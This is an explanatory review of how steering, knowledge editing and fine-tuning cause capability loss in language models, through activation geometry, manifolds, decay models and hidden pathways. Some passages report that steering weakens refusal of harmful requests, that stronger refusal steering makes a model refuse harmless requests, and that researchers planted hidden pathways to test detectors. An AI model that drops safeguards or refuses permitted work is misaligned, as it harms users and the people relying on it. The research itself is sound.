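# Representation geometry and capability loss when language models are steered, edited or fine-tuned

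## Representations, their geometry and the ways to change them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Representation geometry is the study of how these activations are arranged: how far apart they are, in which directions they spread, and whether they follow straight lines or curves. This matters in practice because people change the behaviour of trained models by changing their activations, either directly or through the weights that produce them. Steering changes activations while the model runs. Knowledge editing changes some of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact, and fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. Any of these methods can make a model worse at tasks it was not meant to affect. Many researchers attribute this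 damage to changes that ignore how the activations are arranged, though a simpler explanation is that the changes were too large.

### Activations and weights

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from it and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds that result to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) examined GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096. A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so we can speak of distances and directions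 between activations.

Much of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of multiplying a vector by a weight matrix. If h is the incoming vector, W the matrix and b a fixed vector called the bias, the output is

h′ = Wh + b

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that this form covers the matrices of both the feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately, and the attention block, which moves information between tokens. W and b are fixed after training, while the activations are computed anew for each input.

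### Concepts as directions

Most steering methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from vectors for single words. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so a male word and its female counterpart differ by roughly the same vector in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and cautions that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

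For a whole activation, the hypothesis amounts to a sum. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give the example of "Paris", which a model might represent by adding together the vectors for "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". In general,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where each a is the vector of one feature (a property of the text, such as being a question or being about dogs) and each z is the strength of that feature in the input. Most of the z's are zero for any given text.

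The number of features, m, can be far larger than the number of dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Packing features this way is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and recover each one, to within a small error, by a weighted sum. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that weighted sums need nearly this many dimensions, whereas a non-linear method of recovery needs only a number proportional to k log(m/k).

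How much of this holds in real models is still unsettled, even though steering is widely used. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. They argue that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A network trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates why. Linear classifiers applied to its activations could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers had them tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead. Even when a feature can be recovered from the activations, this does not prove that the model uses it to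 produce its output, and steering with that feature depends on the model using it.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to compute a steering vector. Researchers run the model on prompts that express a concept and on contrasting prompts that do not, average each group's activations at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. To steer the model, they multiply this vector by a steering strength and add the result to the model's activations.

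### Uneven spread, overlap and curves

The recipe treats activation space as if it were the same everywhere and in every direction. It is not.

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, a property called anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors concentrated in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have similar vectors. More recent work suggests that anisotropy may be a useful form of compression, though researchers first took it for a defect. Salfati found that 2 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream hold 90% of its variance after block 3.

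Salfati's next experiment shows that the other 766 directions matter too. Keeping only the 8 directions of greatest variance in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 95% of the variance, but it raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Salfati also nudged the activations slightly along each direction in turn and found that, averaged over tokens, the output is about equally sensitive to all 768. The variance along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the later layers depend on it.

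There is also no agreed figure for how many dimensions a model's activations occupy. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank, which reflects how evenly the activations' spread is shared among directions, in Llama 3.1 8B and other models. The effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for the outputs of attention blocks and about 90% for the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single layer adds to Llama's residual stream is concentrated in roughly 500–800 of 4,096 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates an intrinsic dimension of 15–22 in models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 numbers.

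These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different models and measure different things. A few directions account for most of the variance, but the many directions with small variance together still raise the effective rank. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a known shape. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since an angle is enough to locate a point on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane. A more crumpled shape can also be described by few coordinates and yet extend into nearly every available dimension. So activations are not confined to a few flat directions with the rest left empty.

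Features also overlap, often in ways that follow their meaning. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use a toy case with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. If we measure each feature by its inner product with the activation (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), pushing the activation one unit towards "rock" lowers the readings for "paper" and "scissors" by half a unit each and does not change those for "heads" and "tails". Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference, since the features share a plane because their meanings are related. They contrast it with incidental interference, where topics such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions only because they almost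 never appear together.

One source of meaningful overlap is the statistics of text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of text. The network placed words that occur together near each other, so the presence of "December" helped it recover "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle, as they do in language models, because January occurs with December and February more often than with August. The network was deliberately simple and was not a language model, so the result shows how such an arrangement can arise but does not prove that larger models acquire theirs in the same way.

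The vectors for two features can overlap without the features interfering. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that a later computation uses to measure it. Their vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet both features can be recovered perfectly, because each feature's measurement vector is perpendicular to the vector that represents the other. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on whether the added vector overlaps with the measurement vectors that the rest of the model uses.

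Models represent some concepts along curves rather than straight lines. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in order around a loop. A straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle of the loop, where no day lies. The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists spirals, for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table.

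### The activation manifold

Mackey and colleagues define the activation manifold as the part of a layer's space where activations occur in practice. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does, whatever its overall form. Xu and colleagues give a probabilistic definition, in which the activations for inputs that the model handles stably nearly always lie within a small distance of some low-dimensional set. An activation far from the manifold is called off-manifold.

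Xu and colleagues state this as an assumption and acknowledge that it may not hold for very large or diverse models. Researchers infer the manifold by fitting a shape to a finite set of activations. To draw the weekday loop, Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged those with the same day as the correct answer, and ran a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages, so the curve between any two neighboring days is interpolated. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for natural inputs that fill those gaps and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous ring.

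A good fit is weak evidence that the data lie on a manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) notes that fitting algorithms return some smooth structure even when the data did not come from one. That paper studies the token vectors that enter the model's first layer, but the caution applies to fitting in general. Bernas and colleagues accordingly assume only that small neighbourhoods look like manifolds, possibly several different ones, without assuming a single smooth surface. Mackey and colleagues describe a shape made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, with curved parts added for concepts like the weekdays. They also tested ways to find the directions that run along the manifold, using a 16-dimensional network whose true structure they knew. Estimates from an activation's nearest neighbours were noisy even there, and the method would need a prohibitive amount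 of data at the size of a real language model. Any reported distance from the manifold is therefore a distance from an approximation of it.

### One formula for three interventions

Steering and weight changes look like different kinds of operation, but Xu and colleagues write them as one. Take the layer h′ = Wh + b, add a change ΔW to the matrix and a change Δb to the bias, and scale the two by the numbers m₁ and m₂. Subtracting the original output from the new one leaves the change in the activation:

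Δh = m₁(ΔW h) + m₂Δb

A steering vector uses only the last term. It leaves W alone and amounts to a new bias, with m₂ as the steering strength.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources and uses only the first term. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA serves as ΔW. A reduces the incoming vector to r numbers, where r is small, and B expands these back to full width. Local weight tuning, which trains a chosen part of the network and freezes the rest, can change both W and b freely, so it uses both terms. Knowledge editing that alters a weight matrix also fits this form, but it usually computes ΔW for a particular fact, whereas fine-tuning learns ΔW from many examples.

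The sizes differ greatly. For one matrix with inputs and outputs of 4,096 numbers, and r set to 8:

| Intervention | Change in the activation | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | mΔb | 4,096 |
| LoRA | m(BAh) | 65,536 |
| Local weight tuning | m(ΔWh + Δb) | 16,781,312 |

The steering term does not contain h, so a steering vector shifts every activation at that layer by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the text. A weight change produces a shift that depends on the input. In the simplest adapter, r is 1, so A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. The adapter takes the inner product of A with the incoming activation and adds that multiple of B. The direction of the shift is fixed, as in steering, but its strength varies with the input and is zero for any activation perpendicular to A. A larger r adds more such pairs, so the direction can vary too.

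A weight change can therefore leave some inputs unaffected, which a constant vector cannot do, but only if training or calculation has found a suitable ΔW, which the formula does not guarantee. The formula also describes only one layer. When several layers are tuned, the h reaching the later ones has already changed. The layers above any intervention also transform the shift further, so even a constant vector can change the output differently for two texts.

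Capability loss is a decline in performance on tasks that the intervention was not meant to affect, such as reasoning, recall and fluent writing. In Xu and colleagues' restaurant example, a readable review shows intact capability whether it is glowing or scathing, while broken words or an unrequested Python script show a loss.

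## How unfamiliar activations can cost a model its abilities

The usual explanation for a loss such as the broken restaurant review is that training only tunes each layer to do something useful with the activations that earlier layers produce during training. If steering or a weight change produces an activation far from these, the next layer still computes an output, but there is no reason to expect that output to be useful.

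Unfamiliar activations in one layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Suppose an intervention adds a large vector after layer 14 of a 28-layer model. In layer 15, neurons that are normally inactive may activate, and others may take values far outside their usual range. Layer 15 adds its output to the residual stream, so layer 16 receives both the original shift and layer 15's response to it. Later layers sometimes compensate. If they don't, the final probabilities change in ways unrelated to the intended concept, and the model may pick a token that makes no sense. Because the model predicts later tokens partly from that one, a single bad choice can disrupt the rest of the answer.

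### Overlapping features

A shift can also do damage when the resulting activations are familiar. As with "rock" and "paper", a push towards one feature also moves those that overlap with it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls such features entangled. In one of Braun's examples, steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. The steered text can still be fluent when this happens.

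*SteeringSafety* (2025) suggests that superposition is the simplest explanation for why steering refusal also shifts social behaviours, but this remains a hypothesis because nobody can yet isolate the overlapping features in a full-sized model. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that some overlap reflects real relations between concepts, and that separating such features may distort them. Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference, and it suggests that some side effects are inherent to the concept itself.

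The steering vector may also point partly in the wrong direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with known feature directions. Clean separation between the two groups of example activations strongly predicted that the computed vector would match the true direction. A vector computed from poorly separated examples is therefore more likely to affect other features too.

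In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. For each steering vector, they found the range of strengths over which the text did not degenerate, then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths in that range. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the pairings of a steering vector with another behaviour showed a significant side effect, with a median change of 0.20–0.25 points across the range. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on the vector's direction. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. These side effects appeared without the general collapse that the off-manifold explanation is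 meant to account for, although fluent text does not prove that the activations stayed near the manifold.

The similarity of two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their side effects. Side effects also depended on which of the two behaviours was steered, whereas an inner product is the same in either order. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. This fits the earlier distinction between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that a later computation uses to measure it. Using only unsteered text, Ong and colleagues estimated how a steering vector changes on its way to a later layer and how to read each behaviour from that layer's activations. Among the 10%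 of side effects they predicted to be largest, they predicted the sign correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

### Measuring the wanted effect and the damage

Xu and colleagues turned the off-manifold explanation into equations. They separate preference, the model's tendency towards the target concept, from utility, its ability to complete the task at all. To measure both, they take a prompt with two matched answers, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review, and compute the probability that the model assigns to each. Call these P₊ and P₋. They assume that each is the product of two independent parts:

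P₊ = U × q

P₋ = U × (1 − q)

U is the probability of completing the task, and q is the probability of choosing the positive version when it does. Dividing the equations cancels U, and adding them cancels q. Xu and colleagues then express both quantities as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

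utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half. For an invented example, suppose P₊ is 0.3 and P₋ is 0.1. Then U is 0.4 and q is 0.75, so the preference log-odds are 1.10 and the utility log-odds are −0.41. If steering changes the two probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, the preference log-odds rise to 2.20 and the utility log-odds fall to −2.20. The model now favours the positive answer over the negative one more strongly, but it is less likely to give either.

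This definition of utility is narrower than the everyday idea of capability. A fluent review that differs in wording from both listed answers counts against the model. Long answers also have tiny probabilities, so Xu and colleagues sometimes average the loss over tokens to make answers of different lengths comparable. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities of whole answers.

The analysis covered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 14. The three datasets were Psychopathy, a classification task about personality; PowerSeeking, which calls for free-form answers; and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The interventions were steering vectors, LoRA and local weight tuning, each multiplied by a range of strengths m.

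The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of intervention. Preference log-odds rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then the curve bent and finally flattened. Utility log-odds peaked near m = 0, declined as the intervention grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

### The decay model

To explain these curves, Xu and colleagues assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. They represent this reliability with a number between 0 and 1. For positive strengths it is

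D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

Increasing the strength of a steering vector moves an activation along a straight line. In this picture, m₊ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, so D is 1 there. L sets how far the activation can go before reliability falls appreciably. It should be large when the line runs nearly parallel to the manifold and small when the line leaves it at a steep angle. The exponent p controls how steeply D falls at greater distances. Negative strengths have their own m₋, L and p, because a model may respond differently when steered in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues chose this formula because it is smooth and falls off gradually, and did not derive it from how the network works.

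The two equations that they fit to the data are

preference log-odds = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility log-odds = β′ D(m) + b′

Here α measures how well the intervention lines up with the preference direction, β and β′ set the starting levels, and b and b′ are constant offsets. Preference depends on a push that grows with m and a reliability that shrinks as m grows. Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is perpendicular to the direction that represents utility, so utility has no such push. This assumption leaves out direct damage through overlapping features, and any such damage would be included in the fitted D.

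An illustrative calculation shows how the two equations interact. Let m₊ = 1, L = 16 and p = 1, with utility log-odds of 4D − 2 and preference log-odds of mD:

| Strength m | D | Utility log-odds | Chance of completing the task | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 1.8 |

Raising the steering strength m from 1 to 5 strengthens the preference but makes failure much more likely. Raising it from 5 to 9 weakens the preference and makes failure even more likely. Preference peaks at a strength of about 4.1, after which the loss of reliability outweighs the extra push. At m = 0, D is 0.94, so a small push slightly improves utility in this example. Xu and colleagues saw such improvements in some experiments and suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold.

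Preference does not have to fall at high strengths. With p = ½ in the same example, it would level off near 4. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports both patterns on AxBench. Concept presence kept rising with strength when researchers steered later layers, but rose and then fell when they steered earlier ones. Instruction following declined with strength for every method.

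### How well the equations fit

Xu and colleagues judge each fit by R², which is 1 when a curve matches the data perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a flat line at the average. Their main results cover two models, three datasets and seven combinations of intervention and training method. All 42 utility fits scored at least 0.96. Most preference fits exceeded 0.95, and the worst was 0.83.

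They also fitted curves to the training prompts and used them, unchanged, to predict results on test prompts. The curves generally predicted well for steering vectors, though with lower scores for preference, and were less reliable for weight changes. For local weight tuning on AxBench with Qwen, the preference R² was −12.03 with one training method and −3.82 with another, far worse than a flat line at the mean. Of the 84 scores, 12 were negative, and 11 of those came from LoRA or local weight tuning. The shifts these two methods produce vary with the input, so a curve fitted to one set of prompts may not describe another.

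Even a perfect fit would not show that leaving the manifold causes the damage. Xu and colleagues never measured an activation's distance from a manifold. They inferred m₊ and L from the same curves that the equations were meant to explain. Across positive and negative strengths, the equations have eight adjustable parameters for utility and nine for preference, enough to match many smooth curves with a peak and two tails. D depends only on m, which for a fixed steering vector measures the size of the shift. The fits are therefore just as compatible with the simpler explanation that larger shifts do more damage, whether or not they move activations off a manifold.

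Other experiments find that the size of the change strongly affects how much damage steering does. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models for and against seven behaviours and measured how much worse they became at predicting ordinary text. The longer the added vector was relative to a typical activation, the greater the damage tended to be (rank correlation 0.819 across the 56 conditions). *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from English to Chinese, also links larger relative changes to unstable or degenerate text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the length of the resulting activation separately affects fluency.

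These findings do not rule out the manifold explanation, because a longer step in a given direction usually ends further from the manifold. Separating the effect of length from that of distance would require comparing steps of equal length that end at different distances from the manifold. Raj compared the learned vectors with random vectors of the same length. The learned vectors raised the probability of the wanted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones had almost no effect. But Raj scored the random vectors only on the wanted behaviour, so the comparison does not show which kind does more damage.

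### Training for preference and utility together

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method called SPLIT. It can train a steering vector, a LoRA adapter or a chosen weight matrix. Write ℓ₊ for the model's loss on the positive answer and ℓ₋ for its loss on the negative one, where a lower loss means a more probable answer. SPLIT minimises

λ₊ℓ₊ + λ₋ℓ₋ + γ max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

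The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility as Xu and colleagues define it. The last term pushes the model to prefer the positive answer by penalising it until the gap between the losses reaches a margin θ. The weights λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the balance between these goals.

On AxBench, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one is low. RePS, an earlier method that also trains on preferences between answers, was the strongest competing method in every case.

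| Model | Intervention | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering vector | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LoRA | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Local weight tuning | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Steering vector | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Local weight tuning | 1.42 | 1.43 |

The unsteered models scored about 0.5, and steering with a simple difference of averages scored about 1.0. SPLIT had the best concept score in all six comparisons but the best combined score in only four, and several margins are tiny for a test of 80 prompts. The clearest gain was for LoRA on Qwen. These results suggest that SPLIT is useful, but they provide little evidence about manifolds, because its training objective doesn't refer to where the activations lie. Training on both answers could help simply because it rewards the model for continuing to write well.

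### Shifts that do no harm

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether three techniques used to explain how models work take activations away from their natural distribution. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations, as steering does. The second replaces an activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part of an activation carries a particular variable and copies that part from one input to another.

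In Llama-family models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the activations altered by each technique were further from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other. These distances are earth mover's distances, the average distance that the points in one set must travel to match another set.

Combining coordinates from two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen in every convex shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

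Moving an activation outside the natural distribution can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 gives W(h + v) = Wh, so that layer's output stays the same however large v is. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything that follows the intervention. They call a shift behaviourally null if adding it leaves the final output unchanged for every activation in a chosen set. They also describe a network that uses only the sign of some number. Changing that number from 2 to 5 may create a combination of activation values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

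### Hidden pathways

Other shifts trigger computations that natural inputs never use, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Their example is a small network that receives four numbers and has three neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

neuron 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

neuron 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers "A" if the neurons' outputs sum to more than zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which switches on neuron 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which switches on neuron 2. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on no neurons. Neuron 3 stays off for all four activations.

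Subtracting the average of B from the average of A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Neurons 1 and 2 stay off, but neuron 3, which no natural input activates, now outputs 0.5, so the network outputs "A". Adding the same vector to the second B activation switches on neuron 1 instead, as some natural A inputs do. One steering vector can therefore work through a normal computation on one input and an abnormal one on another.

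The average of two familiar activations can be unfamiliar to the later layers. In the same example, the average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three neurons at zero, so the network does not recognise it as A.

A hidden pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that neuron 3 also contributes to a third answer, C, alongside a signal from the context. When the context signal is weak, the steered network still answers A. When the signal is somewhat stronger, but still too weak to produce C in the unsteered network, neuron 3's contribution changes the answer to C. Similarly, a steering vector could pass a benchmark and then fail on prompts the benchmark does not include.

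To keep altered activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues use the Counterfactual Latent loss, a penalty that they add when training DAS. If an intervention should produce an activation with certain values of the variables, they collect natural activations that already have those values and average them to obtain a target, h_CL. For an altered activation ĥ, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

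The first term is half the squared distance to the target, and the second decreases as the altered activation's direction gets closer to the target's. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual DAS loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate.

They also tested a version that penalises only the parts of the activation that carry the relevant variables. On synthetic data with ten classes, it cut the earth mover's distance along those parts from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance during training was associated with lower accuracy on a different set of classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. However, the penalty reduces harmless shifts as well as harmful ones,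 and it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Its target is also an average, so it can have the same weakness as the average in the small network.

### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so a detector for them cannot be tested against known cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B. The test tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun and choosing "he" or "she". They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and did not change the model's normal answers.

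Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. They counted an intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer only when the planted pathways were switched on.

Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the activations can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's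 own mechanism often needs a larger one.

An alternative measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tracks the intervention's effects in later layers. It records the range of values that each later neuron takes on natural prompts with the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the model's margin between the two answers disappears. The score is zero for a harmless shift that later layers ignore, and high when the intervention's success depends on neurons outside their normal range.

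When the planted pathways produced such out-of-range neurons, this test scored 0.82–1.00. Scores fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when Liu and Chen spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Moving the later activations onto a surface fitted through nearby natural activations before applying the limits raised most scores to 0.73–0.85, but Qwen still scored 0.48 on the pronoun task.

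Training an intervention can make the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with detectable planted pathways, those pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for moving later activations away from their natural region cut that share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Geometry was therefore useful here at the later layers rather than at the point of intervention.

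In the original models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successes with the standard techniques relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. These techniques included adding a difference of averages at up to five times its normal strength. But in one set of tests on Qwen, a restricted form of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions relied on out-of-range neurons in 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates because the original model has no answer key to check them against.

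These low rates do not show that steering is harmless. The test detected 80–94% of the planted pathways' wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unnatural. It also covered only interventions that produced the intended word in a choice between two. The experiment did not examine incoherent text or wrong answers to unrelated questions, which is how capability loss often appears.

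## Choosing a steering strength and measuring what it costs

Steering must be strong enough to change the model's behavior without damaging its other abilities. The strength at which damage begins depends on the model, the layer and the steering vector. Researchers look for it by running a sweep, in which they try a range of strengths and measure both the intended effect and the model's other abilities at each one.

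### Running a sweep

A sweep starts by scoring the unsteered model on the wanted behaviour and on general capabilities. These are commonly fluency, measured by perplexity; knowledge, measured by MMLU (four-option questions on academic subjects); and reasoning, measured by GSM8K (school maths problems solved with written working). Repeating this baseline shows how much the scores vary by chance. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) reports that the unsteered Gemma 2 2B had a standard deviation across runs of 2.8 points on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only 0.04 on MMLU. A two-point change is well outside this variation on MMLU but within it on HarmBench.

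The next step is to run the same tests at several strengths. Cho and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards refusing harmful requests and defined a strength of 1 as the average level of the chosen features when the model answered correctly.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
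| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Raising the steering strength from 1 to 1.5 adds many unwanted refusals but no wanted ones. At 2 the model collapses and refuses almost nothing. The wanted effect rises and then falls, which is consistent with the decay model. The MMLU score barely changes when the model collapses, so a developer who plotted only MMLU against strength would have missed it.

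The last step is to decide how much loss is acceptable and choose the strength with the largest intended effect within that limit. Cho and colleagues recommend a strength of 1. A developer who will let the model refuse at most 10% of harmless requests would have to stop at 0.5. It is safer to set the limit before looking at the results and to test the chosen strength on new prompts, because the best score in a sweep is usually partly due to luck.

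### Comparing methods at equal effect

Steering strengths from different methods are not comparable. A strength of 2 may mean twice a feature's average activation in one method and twice its maximum in another, and the steering vectors also differ in length. Methods can be compared fairly by finding the strength at which each produces the same intended effect, then comparing the capability losses at those strengths.

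Cho and colleagues provide such a case, with higher MMLU scores as the wanted effect. Steering raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy to 55.5% and fine-tuning raised it to 55.8%, but they got there differently:

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Side effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 697 | 182 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,616 | 1,108 | 0.41 |

The side effect ratio is the number of answers that changed for the worse divided by the number that changed at all. Both methods had a net gain of a little over 500 correct answers, but fine-tuning made six times as many answers worse. The ratio is best reported with the raw counts, because a method that makes one of two changed answers worse scores 0.5, and so does a method that makes 1,000 of 2,000 worse. It also covers only the task that the researchers steered for, so it cannot detect losses on other tasks.

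### Amplifying sparse-autoencoder features

Some of the largest reported losses come from steering with a sparse autoencoder. In the form that Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, give, it has two parts:

encoder: z = f(Wᵀh + bₑ)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z of feature strengths. The function f sets most of them to zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU does the same to values below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of D, and adds up the results. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to.

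To steer, researchers can clamp one feature's strength to a constant c. They decode the altered list and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

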